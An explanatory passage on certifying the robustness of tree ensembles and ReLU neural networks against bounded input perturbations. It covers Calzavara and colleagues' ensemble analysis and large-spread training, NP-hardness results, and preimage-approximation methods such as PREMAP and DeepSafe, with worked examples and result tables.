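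3. *At least one box could have either label.* The algorithm splits the candidate into smaller ones and evaluates those in a later round.

To split a candidate, the algorithm chooses a feature and a threshold v inside the original box. If the attacker can add any amount from L to H to that feature, the algorithm cuts the original box at v + L, v and v + H. With v = 10 and changes of up to 2 in either direction, it would cut (5, 15] into (5, 8], (8, 10], (10, 12] and (12, 15]. Only inputs in the two middle pieces can cross the threshold. The algorithm then trims each piece's altered box to the values the attacker could reach from that piece.

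These cuts suit attackers who can raise or lower a feature by the same amount. If the attacker can lower a feature by up to 2 but never raise it, a threshold of 10 gives cuts at 8 and 10, although only inputs in (10, 12] can cross the threshold. The analysis is still sound, but it may need more splits or certify less.

### Why the algorithm can stop at any time

Each split adds candidates, and for a large ensemble the pool may never empty in practice. The algorithm can still stop after any round and return every candidate it has not discarded, including those it has not finished examining.

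Stopping early is safe because of a property that holds after every step. Whenever the ensemble gives different labels to an input x and an altered version z, some remaining candidate has x in its original box and z in its altered box. We have already seen that this is true of the initial pool, and each of the three operations preserves it:

- The algorithm discards a candidate only if the ensemble gives the same label to everything in both boxes. Such a candidate cannot contain x and z, because their labels differ.
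- When the algorithm splits a candidate that contains x and z, at least one of the pieces contains them both.
- Setting a candidate aside does not remove it from the result.

The original boxes of the remaining candidates therefore always cover the whole unstable set, and everything outside them is certified stable. More rounds can only enlarge the certified region, and every input in it is stable even if the operator stops early.

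The soundness theorem for ensembles assumes that the evaluation of a box includes every label the ensemble can give there, and that splitting a box does not lose any attack. Any other way of evaluating or splitting boxes that meets these conditions would also be sound.

Calzavara and colleagues leave gradient-boosted trees to future work. Adding up the trees' lowest possible scores, and separately their highest, would satisfy the first condition. VoTE bounds an ensemble's output this way. The initial pool would also have to change, because a boosted tree can change the ensemble's prediction by giving a lower score to the same label. The single-tree analysis would need to compare all leaves with different scores, which would produce many more candidates.

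The order of the work matters if the algorithm may have to stop early. Each round splits only the first 5% of the candidates in a queue. Candidates that come from the fewest earlier splits go first, so that no candidate takes up too much time before the others have been tried. Ties go to the candidates with the fewest undecided trees on the original box, because they are likely to be the easiest to certify. When several threads share the work, the program assigns candidates to them in turn so that no thread gets all the hard ones.

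Calzavara and colleagues tested the effect of stopping early on an ensemble of 17 trees for the Diabetes dataset. The share of test inputs they could certify as robust rose considerably over the first 120 rounds and then levelled off.

### Where the analysis loses precision

Counting votes box by box ignores the connections between trees. If x1 is 11, an attacker who can change it by up to 2 can reach any value in [9, 13]. On this box, tree 3 always votes +1, but trees 1 and 2 can each vote either way. One guaranteed vote out of three is not a majority, so the count allows either label. But trees 1 and 2 cannot both vote −1 at the same point, so the majority is +1 everywhere in the box.

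Splitting the box solves this problem. If we cut it at 10 and 12, we get [9, 10], (10, 12] and (12, 13]. Trees 2 and 3 predict +1 throughout the first piece, all three trees do in the second, and trees 1 and 3 do in the third, so each piece has a proven majority for +1. In general, once the boxes are as small as the cells of the grid, every tree's prediction is constant within each box, but by then there may be billions of boxes.

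Another loss of precision remains no matter how finely the algorithm splits. Suppose we replace tree 3 with a tree that votes +1 if x2 is at most 5. The attacker's budget allows a change of up to 2 in either x1 or x2, but not both. In one candidate from the new tree, x2 moves from (3, 5] to (5, 7] and x1 can take any value. Trees 1 and 2 are undecided on both boxes, so the algorithm splits the candidate. If it cuts x1 around the threshold at 10, one piece has x1 in (10, 12].

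The ensemble is stable on this piece. All three trees vote +1 there, and the attacker can flip only one of them, either the new tree by raising x2 or one of trees 1 and 2 by changing x1. The algorithm can't prove this, because when it trims the altered box, it lets every feature change by its full amount, regardless of the budget. The altered box therefore has x1 in (8, 14] and x2 in (5, 7]. The new tree votes −1 there and the other two are undecided, so the count allows either label.

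Smaller pieces have the same problem. The attacker can bring any x1 in (10, 12] down to 10 or less by subtracting 2, so every altered box includes some inputs with the label −1. The algorithm therefore reports the whole piece as possibly unstable. This would be correct for an attacker who could change both features, but here it is a false alarm.

The total loss of precision was small in the experiments. Calzavara and colleagues analysed 24 ensembles of five, seven or nine trees of depth 3, with an attacker who could change one feature. The share of test inputs they could certify as robust was between 0 and 0.026 below the true share, whereas for single trees the two shares were equal. They do not report how much of this gap came from unfinished splitting and how much from ignoring the budget.

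## What precision costs in computing time, and trees trained to lower the cost

Checking one input against a single tree takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, but no known method is fast for every ensemble. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive total score is NP-complete. A method that always decided this quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

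Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an ensemble. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes a feature that counts as true above 0.5, and each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. If there are 13 clauses, for example, each tree outputs −13 at the one leaf where its clause is false and 1 at every other leaf. The outputs add up to a score of 13 if every clause holds and at most −13 + 12 = −1 if any fails, so the score is positive only at inputs that solve the puzzle.

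If an attacker can set every feature to any value, the ensemble is stable at any input with a negative score exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so checking even one input can be as hard as 3-SAT. Once someone has found an attack, they can easily confirm it by running the ensemble on the altered input. A certificate of stability has to prove that no attack exists, and nobody knows of a similarly short proof of that in general.

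This also limits exact maps of the whole space, which would let us answer the question for any input by look-up. If we could always compute such a map quickly, in a form that is quick to search, we could also solve 3-SAT quickly. Unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, the exact map of some ensembles must take very long to compute or be too large to use.

The result concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles people train in practice may be easier. They wrote the search for the smallest successful attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with good solvers. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold and a variable for each leaf. Its constraints keep the thresholds on a feature consistent (a value below 10 is also below 12), select one leaf per tree, and require the total score to fall on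 the other side of the boundary. The solver minimises the distance from the original input. Kantchelian and colleagues found the running times acceptable on common models.

### The cost of the 2022 analysis

Calzavara and colleagues ran their ensemble analysis with 20 threads on trees of depth 3. The datasets had 8 to 48 features, each scaled to the range 0 to 1.

The gap between the certified and the true share of robust inputs averaged 0.017 for ordinary random forests and 0.007 for ensembles trained with TREANT, which had no gap on one dataset. This may be because robust training leaves fewer inputs near thresholds that affect the prediction, so fewer candidates need splitting. However, the test sets were small. The largest gap, 0.026 on Diabetes, comes to four of about 154 test records. The test inputs also come from the same source as the training data, so these figures are weak evidence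 of precision in parts of the space that contain no data.

The running time grew quickly with the number of trees. On Diabetes, a complete analysis took seconds for 9 trees, about 12 seconds for 11, and about 16 minutes for 17. Between 11 and 17 trees, the time roughly doubled with each added tree, on average. This comparison is rough because the researchers trained the 11 trees against a stronger attacker. If the time kept doubling, 27 trees would take around 11 days.

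Stopping once the estimates level off saves some of this time. The estimates for the 17 trees leveled off after about 120 rounds, but a plateau alone does not prove that an estimate is close to the true value.

A larger attack budget added much less time. As the number of features the attacker could change rose from one to five, the time to analyze the 11 trees rose from about 12 seconds to about 40. These trees were shallow, though, and the increase could be larger for deeper ones. Whatever the budget, a leaf at depth 3 has at most eight symbolic attacks, compared with a limit of 32,768 at depth 15.

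The number of features also affects computing time. Calzavara and colleagues report that preliminary experiments on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, suggested scalability problems, but they give no timings. They add that other researchers who wanted guarantees for all inputs needed three days to train one ensemble to detect spam links on Twitter.

All of these models are tiny by practical standards. Seventeen trees of depth 3 have at most 136 leaves and 119 thresholds in total, while practitioners often train boosted ensembles with hundreds of trees.

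### Larger ensembles in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has reached larger models, usually by computing less than a full map. Naik and colleagues tested their counting tool on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. In each case, they estimated how many cells of the threshold grid have a neighbour, one threshold away along a chosen feature, where the output differs by more than a set amount. The tool solved 1,552 of 3,194 cases within 30 minutes, while the best general-purpose counting program solved 721. For models with more than 400 thresholds, the tool finished fewer than half of the cases.

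That is several times the size of the 2022 models, but the task is different. The attacker can cross only one threshold, and the result is an estimated count, without a list of the cells. The estimate is designed to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. That is not enough to certify a particular input, which requires a guarantee without exceptions.

Researchers are also encoding larger models for exact solvers. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) encodes all 2,380 leaves of a boosted model of 100 trees as a single formula for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. The model predicts lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake.

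Even for a single input, the time needed to compute an exact answer rises steeply with the size of the model. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) ran the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues on random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. The running time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

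Gerlach and colleagues also found that the training method affects how long verification takes. Boosted ensembles were often about ten times faster to verify than random forests. The two most efficient methods for training robust forests took seconds at most, but the resulting models took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. TREANT's forests were quicker to verify but took 2,905 seconds to train on a dataset of 351 records. Some of these differences may come from model size, since the researchers tuned the number and depth of the trees separately for each method.

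Calzavara and colleagues published a training method designed to make verification fast. Two years later, Gerlach and colleagues mistakenly wrote that nobody had designed one.

### Trees whose attacks add up

Ensembles are hard to verify because attacks on different trees can conflict, as they did for trees 1 and 2 in the three-tree example. A verifier has to search for compatible attacks, and there can be exponentially many combinations to try.

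Calzavara and colleagues (2023) avoid the search by training ensembles in which these conflicts cannot occur. Let k be the most that the attacker can change a feature. An ensemble is *large-spread* if, whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds on it are more than 2k apart. Thresholds within a single tree can be any distance apart.

The three voting trees have thresholds at 10, 12 and 17. If the attacker can change x1 by up to 2, the ensemble is large-spread only if thresholds in different trees are more than 4 apart. The thresholds at 10 and 12 are too close, but moving the first from 10 to 7 would meet the requirement.

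The attacker can push a feature across a threshold v only if the feature's original value is within k of v. If that value were also within k of a threshold v′ in another tree, v and v′ would be at most 2k apart, which the definition rules out. The attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree. The smallest attacks on two different trees must then change different features, so the attacker can combine them without either one undoing the other.

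This makes it possible to check an input one tree at a time. For m trees that vote between two labels, with m odd, the method works as follows:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong label. This is the distance to the nearest leaf with that label, and it is 0 if the tree already votes for it. Ignore the tree if the distance is more than k.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees remain, the attacker cannot get a majority, so the ensemble is stable at this input.
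3. Otherwise, take the (m + 1)/2 trees with the smallest distances and combine those distances into the size of one joint attack. The ensemble is unstable if the result is at most k, and stable otherwise.

Because the attacks change different features, the size of the combined attack is easy to compute from their individual distances. For an L∞ attacker, it is the largest of the distances. For L1, which adds up the changes to all features, it is their sum. For L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

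For example, suppose three trees need changes of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and k is 1. The attacker has to flip two trees and would choose the first two. The joint attack has size 0.7 under L∞ and about 0.92 under L2, so the ensemble is unstable against both attackers. Under L1, the size is 1.3, so the ensemble is stable.

With N nodes in total, the check takes time proportional to N + m log m, where the m log m term comes from sorting the distances. Calzavara and colleagues removed the number of features from this formula by updating a single running distance on the way down each tree instead of storing a box at every node.

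The condition is very strict for L0 attackers. They can move a feature past any threshold, so no two trees can use the same feature.

### Training a large-spread ensemble

Ordinary training almost never produces a large-spread ensemble. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained with standard software, every pair of trees violated the condition, apparently because the trees reused a few important features with the same thresholds. The researchers also proved that choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard.

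Their training algorithm therefore moves thresholds as well as choosing trees. It trains a forest several times larger than necessary and picks one tree from it at random. It then repeatedly picks the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features and pushes the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of attempts, it discards the tree and tries another. For large ensembles, it can also divide the features among groups of trees so trees in different groups never conflict.

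The hard problem has thus moved from verification to training, which happens once. A poor solution there reduces accuracy somewhat or requires a few more attempts, but it cannot lead to a false certificate. In the experiments, training 75 trees took at most 145 seconds, and the slowest case with 101 trees of depth 6 took about half an hour.

The restriction reduced accuracy more on some datasets than on others. These are the results for 101 trees of depth 6 against the strongest L∞ attacker that Calzavara and colleagues tried on each dataset:

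| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary forest | Robustness, large-spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (two digits) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST (two types of clothing) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.89 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam (spam) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The ranges are for forests that Silva, the earlier verifier by Ranzato and Zanella, could not fully check in the time allowed.

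Calzavara and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable, and in most of their tests it was no more than 0.03. But the two largest losses were on the two security datasets. The malware detector went from 2 errors per 100 files to 12, and the spam detector lost 0.09 in accuracy and gained only 0.01 in robustness. The spam detector did better against weaker attackers. At the smallest perturbation, its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.91 and its robustness rose from 0.88 to 0.90.

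Large perturbations limit the number of trees in a large-spread ensemble. In the 2022 experiments, the attacker could change a feature of the Breast Cancer data by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thresholds on the same feature in different trees would then have to be more than 0.3 apart, so at most four trees could use any one feature. With ten features, the ensemble could have at most 40 trees, and only if each tree used a single feature. The limit was looser in the 2023 experiments, where the datasets had between 254 and 784 features and the largest perturbation was 0.015.

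Where the condition is practical, it saves much time. Calzavara and colleagues checked the whole MNIST test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. On an ordinary forest of the same size, Silva took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 GB, and returned no result for 190 images within the one-minute limit per image. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 unresolved.

### Boosted ensembles

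The method above counts votes, so it does not apply to gradient-boosted ensembles, which add up scores. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to these ensembles.

With majority voting, every flipped tree is worth one vote, so the attacker should always start with the tree that takes the smallest change to the input to flip. In a boosted ensemble, a tree that takes a larger change may shift the score much more. The 2024 method therefore assigns each leaf that the attacker can reach an *adversarial gain*, which is how far moving the input to that leaf pushes the total score towards the wrong label.

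An L∞ attacker can change every feature by up to k, so attacks on different trees do not share a limited budget. In each tree, the attacker should pick the reachable leaf that moves the score furthest towards the other label. Suppose an ensemble gives an input a score of 0.7 and labels anything from 0 upwards as positive. If the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in its three trees, the lowest score it can reach is 0.1, so the prediction is stable. This check takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

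For L0, L1 and L2 attackers, the trees do share a budget, and Calzavara and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard again, even for large-spread ensembles. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given target. Suppose the list is 3, 5 and 8, and the target is 11. Each number becomes a tree with one test on its own feature. Flipping the tree for 3 uses about 3 units of an L1 budget and adds 3 to the score, and likewise for the others. The attacker has a budget of 11 and needs to add at least 11 to the score, so they succeed only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do.

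Like subset sum, this problem is easy when the numbers are small. Calzavara and colleagues treat the attack as a knapsack problem, in which a buyer with a limited budget chooses the most valuable set of items. Their table has a row for each tree and a column for each possible budget. Each entry is the largest gain the attacker can get from the trees up to that row with that budget, either by leaving the current tree alone or by moving the input to one of its reachable leaves. For an L0 attacker who can change three features, the table has only four columns.

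For L1 and L2, the distances must first be converted to whole numbers, and keeping many decimal places makes the table very wide. A user can save time by rounding each distance down and the attacker's limit up. This favours the attacker, so the check remains sound but may fail to certify some stable inputs.

Boosted ensembles are also simpler to train than forests. Boosting builds trees one after another, so the researchers modified LightGBM, a popular boosting library, to block any threshold too close to one in an earlier tree. Against L∞ attackers, the resulting models matched the accuracy of ordinary boosted ensembles to two decimal places on all three datasets. Against L0 and L1 attackers, they lost at most 0.03 in accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosting copes better with the restriction because each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

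Large-spread models were usually more robust than ordinary ones. One exception was on Fashion-MNIST with the strongest L1 attacker, where robustness was 0.66 for the large-spread model and 0.72 for the ordinary one.

The researchers then compared verification times on 500 test inputs, using ordinary ensembles with the same number of trees and nodes:

| Dataset and attacker | Ordinary ensemble, existing verifier | Large-spread ensemble |
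| --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, strongest L∞ | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Webspam, strongest L∞ | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Webspam, L0 with three features | 902 s | 2 s |
| MNIST, strongest L∞ | 3 s | 3 s |
| MNIST, weakest L∞ | 1 s | 13 s |

In the MNIST rows, Silva verified the ordinary ensemble without difficulty, even though the problem is NP-hard in the worst case. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The large-spread condition adds a guarantee, before training starts, that verification against an L∞ attacker will be fast.

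### A fast test without a map

With either kind of large-spread ensemble, we can quickly check whether a given input is stable, but we do not get a list of the stable regions, and such a list could be enormous. Consider 101 voting trees and an L∞ attacker. For each tree, the single-tree analysis can find the region where the attacker can make the tree vote −1. An input with the label +1 is unstable if it lies in at least 51 of these regions. To write out the unstable set as boxes, we would have to intersect the regions for every group of 51 trees, and there are about 2 × 10^29 such groups. Many of the intersections would be empty, but finding out which ones is itself a large search. The fast check in effect keeps the 101 regions separate and counts how many contain a new input, which is much easier.

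The fast check is enough to tell us whether an ensemble is stable at every point within ε of x, against an L∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to δ. From those points, the attacker can reach everything within δ + ε of x, so we can check x once with that larger limit, as long as thresholds in different trees are more than 2(δ + ε) apart. This single check covers infinitely many inputs, but only around an x that we have already chosen. We would still need a map or a way of sampling the space to find out where the stable regions are or how much of the space they fill. Calzavara and colleagues leave the extension to guarantees that do not depend on a test set for future work.

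## Finding constant regions of neural networks by bounding their outputs

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, so a stability analysis can start from a list of its leaves. A neural network has no leaves. It consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total h. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs h when h is positive and 0 otherwise:

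ReLU(h) = max(h, 0)

The last layer outputs one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

Once we know which units have a positive total, the network reduces to a linear function of its input. Every decision region therefore consists of pieces with flat sides. Exact methods go through these pieces one by one, but n units allow up to 2^n combinations of which totals are positive. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an exact method on a network with two inputs and only 20 hidden units (those between the input and the output), and it took about 53 minutes per label.

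Faster methods compute a lower bound on how far one label's score exceeds the others across a range of inputs. If the bound is positive, the prediction is constant on that range.

### Bounding a score with intervals

The simplest method computes an interval for every unit, much as a program analyser does for every variable. It needs two rules:

- For the lowest value of a weighted sum, take the lower end of each interval with a positive weight and the upper end of each interval with a negative weight. For the highest value, do the reverse.
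- If h lies in [l, u], then ReLU(h) lies in [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

Consider a network with one input x and the score

s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.2,

which predicts +1 if s(x) is above 0 and −1 otherwise. Suppose we want to prove that the prediction is +1 for every x in [0.3, 0.9]. On this range, ReLU(x) lies in [0.3, 0.9]. The total x − 0.5 lies in [−0.2, 0.4], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.4]. The score is then at least 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.3 and at most 0.9 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.7. This interval contains both signs, so it proves nothing.

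The true score equals x − 0.2 up to x = 0.5 and stays at 0.3 after that, so it never leaves [0.1, 0.3]. The lower bound is −0.3 because it combines the value of ReLU(x) at x = 0.3 with the value of ReLU(x − 0.5) at x = 0.9, although no single input produces both values. Counting the votes of a tree ensemble box by box has the same flaw.

Cutting the range helps here too. On the halves [0.3, 0.6] and [0.6, 0.9], the lower bound is exactly 0, which is not enough to prove the prediction, and a single cut anywhere else leaves at least one part unproved. With three parts, [0.3, 0.5], [0.5, 0.7] and [0.7, 0.9], the lower bound is 0.1 on each, which proves the prediction for the whole range.

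### Bounding it with straight lines

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, so that x stays in the formula. If a unit's total h lies in [l, u], there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the unit is inactive and ReLU(h) = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the unit is active and ReLU(h) = h.
- If l < 0 < u, then αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line in the last case joins the ReLU's values at l and u. Researchers usually call a unit in this case "unstable", but the term is unrelated to unstable inputs, and "undecided" is clearer.

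In the example, ReLU(x) is active on [0.3, 0.9] and equals x. The other unit is undecided, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so

ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.4(x − 0.3)/0.6 = (2/3)(x − 0.3).

Substituting this into the score gives

s(x) ≥ x − (2/3)(x − 0.3) − 0.2 = x/3.

On [0.3, 0.9], x/3 is at least 0.1. A single step has proved what intervals could prove only after two cuts.

The upper bound, x − α(x − 0.5) − 0.2, depends on α. Its maximum is 0.7 when α = 0, the same value that intervals give, and 0.3 when α = 1, which is the true maximum. Verifiers adjust α for each undecided unit to tighten the bounds as much as they can.

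In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. It replaces each unit with its lower line where the unit's weight is positive and with its upper line where the weight is negative, until only the inputs are left. This gives the lower bound a·x + b ≤ s(x). Each unit's lines depend on its l and u, so the method first has to bound the earlier layers in the same way. Each undecided unit adds error, and in large networks the final bound can be very loose.

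The prediction is now provably constant on [0.3, 0.9], but an attacker who can change x by up to 0.05 can move an input at 0.32 to 0.27, outside the range we analysed. We therefore have to shrink the range by the perturbation set, 0.05 at each end, which leaves [0.35, 0.85] as the certified stable region. The input at 0.32 is also stable, because the network predicts +1 everywhere above 0.2, but the analysis has not proved it.

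### Taking the ranges from data

In the example, we chose the range ourselves. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) takes its ranges from labelled data. It first clusters the data with k-means, which groups points around central points. It then splits any cluster that contains more than one label, until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster gives a candidate region: all points within distance r of the cluster's centre, where r is the average distance of the cluster's points from that centre.

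Reluplex, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, checked each region. For each rival label, it searched the region for an input where the rival scored at least as high as the cluster's label. If it proved that no such input existed for any rival, the prediction was constant on the region.

One test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network takes five inputs and recommends one of five turns. Reluplex proved 18 of the 40 densest clusters constant, with a time limit of 12 hours each. It found counterexamples in six and ran out of time on at least one label in 12 others. On the MNIST digit images, none of the ten densest clusters was constant. In eight of them, Reluplex found a counterexample for every rival label.

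The 18 proved regions are also much smaller than the clusters. Gopinath and colleagues built the clusters with straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot handle, so they checked the points within an L1 distance of r instead. They acknowledge that the proof holds only for this part of the cluster. In five dimensions, it makes up about 5% of the full ball's volume. The perturbation set shrinks the stable region further, to a radius of r − 5δ, because an attacker who can change each of the five inputs by up to δ can add up to 5δ to the L1 distance.

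Clustering also finds regions only where there are data, and a single counterexample disqualifies a whole region even if the prediction is constant on nearly all of it.

### Letting the bounds shape the region

PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids guessing the region's shape in advance. It starts with a box of inputs and a chosen label. For each rival label i, let g_i(x) be the chosen label's score minus the rival's. Linear relaxation gives a bound g_i(x) ≥ a_i·x + b_i that holds throughout the box. PREMAP then keeps

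P = { x in the box : a_i·x + b_i ≥ 0 for every rival i }.

P is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. No other label can score higher than the chosen one anywhere in P, so (ties aside) P is an under-approximation of the chosen label's decision region within the box. The name PREMAP comes from "preimage", the mathematical term for the set of inputs that produce a given output.

On the wider range [0, 0.9], the same network predicts +1 for every x above 0.2. The total x − 0.5 now lies in [−0.5, 0.4], so ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ (4/9)x. The lower bound on the score is therefore (5/9)x − 0.2, which is positive for x above 0.36. PREMAP would keep the part from 0.36 to 0.9, about 77% of the true region.

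To recover the rest, PREMAP splits the box and computes new bounds for each part. If we cut the range at its midpoint, 0.45, the unit ReLU(x − 0.5) is inactive on the left, so the bound there is exactly x − 0.2, which is positive above 0.2. On the right, the bound is x/9 + 0.2, which is always positive. Together, the two parts give the exact region.

The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. Choose the part where the polytope leaves out the most of the true region, as estimated by sampling.
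2. Cut that part in two, either at the midpoint of one input feature or at the point where one undecided unit switches on.
3. Bound the scores again on both new parts, and adjust the lines to make the polytopes as large as possible.
4. Stop when the polytopes cover a target share of the region, or after a set number of rounds.

The operator can stop after any round and keep a valid result, as with the 2022 analysis of tree ensembles. Sampling affects only the choice of cuts and lines and the coverage estimate.

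### Cutting on an input or on a neuron

Cutting on inputs works well when there are few inputs. PREMAP tries a cut on every feature and keeps the one that improves the region most. Early on, the polytopes are often empty whichever feature it tries, so it also measures how close the sampled points come to satisfying the bounds. This halved the average computing time on the control tasks described below, compared with an earlier version that used only volume.

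In high dimension, the number of boxes grows too fast. Halving the range of every feature once produces 2^d boxes, or about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Making only a few cuts hardly helps, because each cut narrows the range of just one pixel. Zhang and colleagues also report that trying all 784 pixels to find the best cut can easily exceed the memory of a graphics processor (GPU).

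Cutting on an undecided neuron with total h splits the inputs into those with h < 0, where the neuron outputs 0, and those with h ≥ 0, where it outputs h. Neither part needs the sloping lines for that neuron any more, which removes the error they introduced.

PREMAP also uses the cut to tighten the bounds on the rest of the network. For any β ≥ 0, adding βh to a lower bound where h ≤ 0, or subtracting βh where h ≥ 0, keeps the bound valid because neither change can raise it. PREMAP searches for values of β that enlarge the polytopes. In one MNIST test, this raised coverage from 0.165 to 0.751.

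For a unit beyond the first layer, the surface h = 0 is usually not flat, so PREMAP approximates it with a flat cut between the unit's lower and upper linear bounds. Zhang and colleagues point out that any such cut keeps the polytopes from overlapping. But the cut alone does not guarantee soundness. Suppose the chosen label leads its rival by 1 − 10 ReLU(h). On the side where the unit is treated as inactive, the computed lead is 1. If that side includes a point with h = 0.5, the true lead there is −4, and the region contains an input with the wrong label. A safe rule is to keep a point on the inactive side only if the upper bound on h is at most 0, and on the active side only if the lower bound is at least 0.

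*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called PREMAP2. It defines each part by the sign of h, which is sound, although the parts may have curved or bent sides. To check whether an input belongs to a part, we run the network and check the sign of h at the unit.

### Shrinking a region made of many pieces

PREMAP returns a region where the prediction is constant, and we still have to shrink it by the perturbation set. For a single polytope and an attacker who can change every feature by up to δ, this is simple. Each condition a·x + b ≥ 0 becomes

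a·x + b ≥ δ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_d|).

Shrinking several polytopes separately would discard stable inputs along their shared borders, as it did for neighbouring leaves with the same label. In the small example, the two parts meet at 0.45, so shrinking them separately would lose the inputs between 0.40 and 0.50.

It is better to over-approximate the regions where the classifier predicts any other label, expand each polytope in the approximation by δ, and remove the expanded polytopes from the box. PREMAP can compute these over-approximations by using upper bounds on the scores instead of lower ones. Expanding overlapping or neighbouring polytopes separately removes no extra inputs, because an input is within δ of the whole region exactly when it is within δ of one of the polytopes. We must also remove the inputs within δ of the edge of the box, because their altered versions may lie outside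 it. In the example, the region for the other labels is [0, 0.2], which expands to [0, 0.25]. After we also remove the inputs near the right-hand edge, those above 0.25 and up to 0.85 are certified stable.

Zhang and colleagues do not take this step. Their results for control tasks describe constant regions, which would shrink by different amounts under different attackers.

### What PREMAP can map

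In the control tasks, each network takes few inputs and chooses an action. The table shows the fraction of one action's region that PREMAP covered within a chosen box, using cuts on inputs. The target coverage was 0.9 for the first two tasks and 0.75 for the others.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.945 | 1.1 s |
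| Avoiding an aircraft collision | 4 | 21 | 15 | 0.908 | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 66 | 0.755 | 31 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 128 | 97 | 0.751 | 76 s |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 8 | 512 | 677 | 0.750 | 590 s |

The figures for the parking and collision tasks are averages over several runs. For collision avoidance, the exact method took about 106 minutes and returned 131 polytopes. It could not handle the three larger networks. Only the parking box covers the full input space. The spacecraft box, for instance, contains only descents that start to the left of the landing pad and drift right.

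For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used a network with six layers of 100 units and cut on neurons. The box contained the permitted changes to one image, and they used PREMAP to look for the altered images that the network still classified correctly. In a patch attack, the attacker can give the pixels in a small rectangle any values.

| Permitted change | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
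| Every pixel by up to 0.06 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 s |
| Every pixel by up to 0.07 | 40 | 0.756 | 29 s |
| Every pixel by up to 0.09 | 563 | 0.751 | 366 s |
| 3 × 3 patch in the centre | 1 | 1.00 | 3 s |
| 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 678 | 0.427 | 514 s |
| 7 × 7 patch in a corner | 7 | 0.861 | 6 s |
| 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 954 | 0.214 | 677 s |

A 16-pixel patch in the centre was much harder than a 49-pixel patch in the corner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence the output more and leave more units undecided.

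These coverage figures mean something different from those for the control tasks, because the box is now the perturbation set A(x) and cannot be shrunk. A coverage of 0.75 does not show that the network is stable at the image, since an attacker can pick an altered version from the uncovered part. Even a coverage of 1.00 is only an estimate from samples, which could miss a small uncovered region.

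This affects a comparison with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that also uses linear relaxation. With changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, α,β-CROWN returned no result within its 300-second limit. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the box "up to sampling error". That doesn't settle whether the image is stable. To settle that, we would have to show that the lower bounds stay positive throughout every part.

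PREMAP gives more information than α,β-CROWN when a network's prediction varies within a box of inputs. On a pole-balancing problem, α,β-CROWN correctly determined that the network did not choose a particular action everywhere in the box. PREMAP returned two polytopes that covered 94.9% of the inputs for which the network did choose that action.

### Convolutional networks and patches

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, are harder to analyse because they contain so many units. The one Björklund and colleagues tested has 28,800 in its first layer, while their fully connected network has 900 hidden units in total. The order of the cuts becomes very important when there are so many units to choose from.

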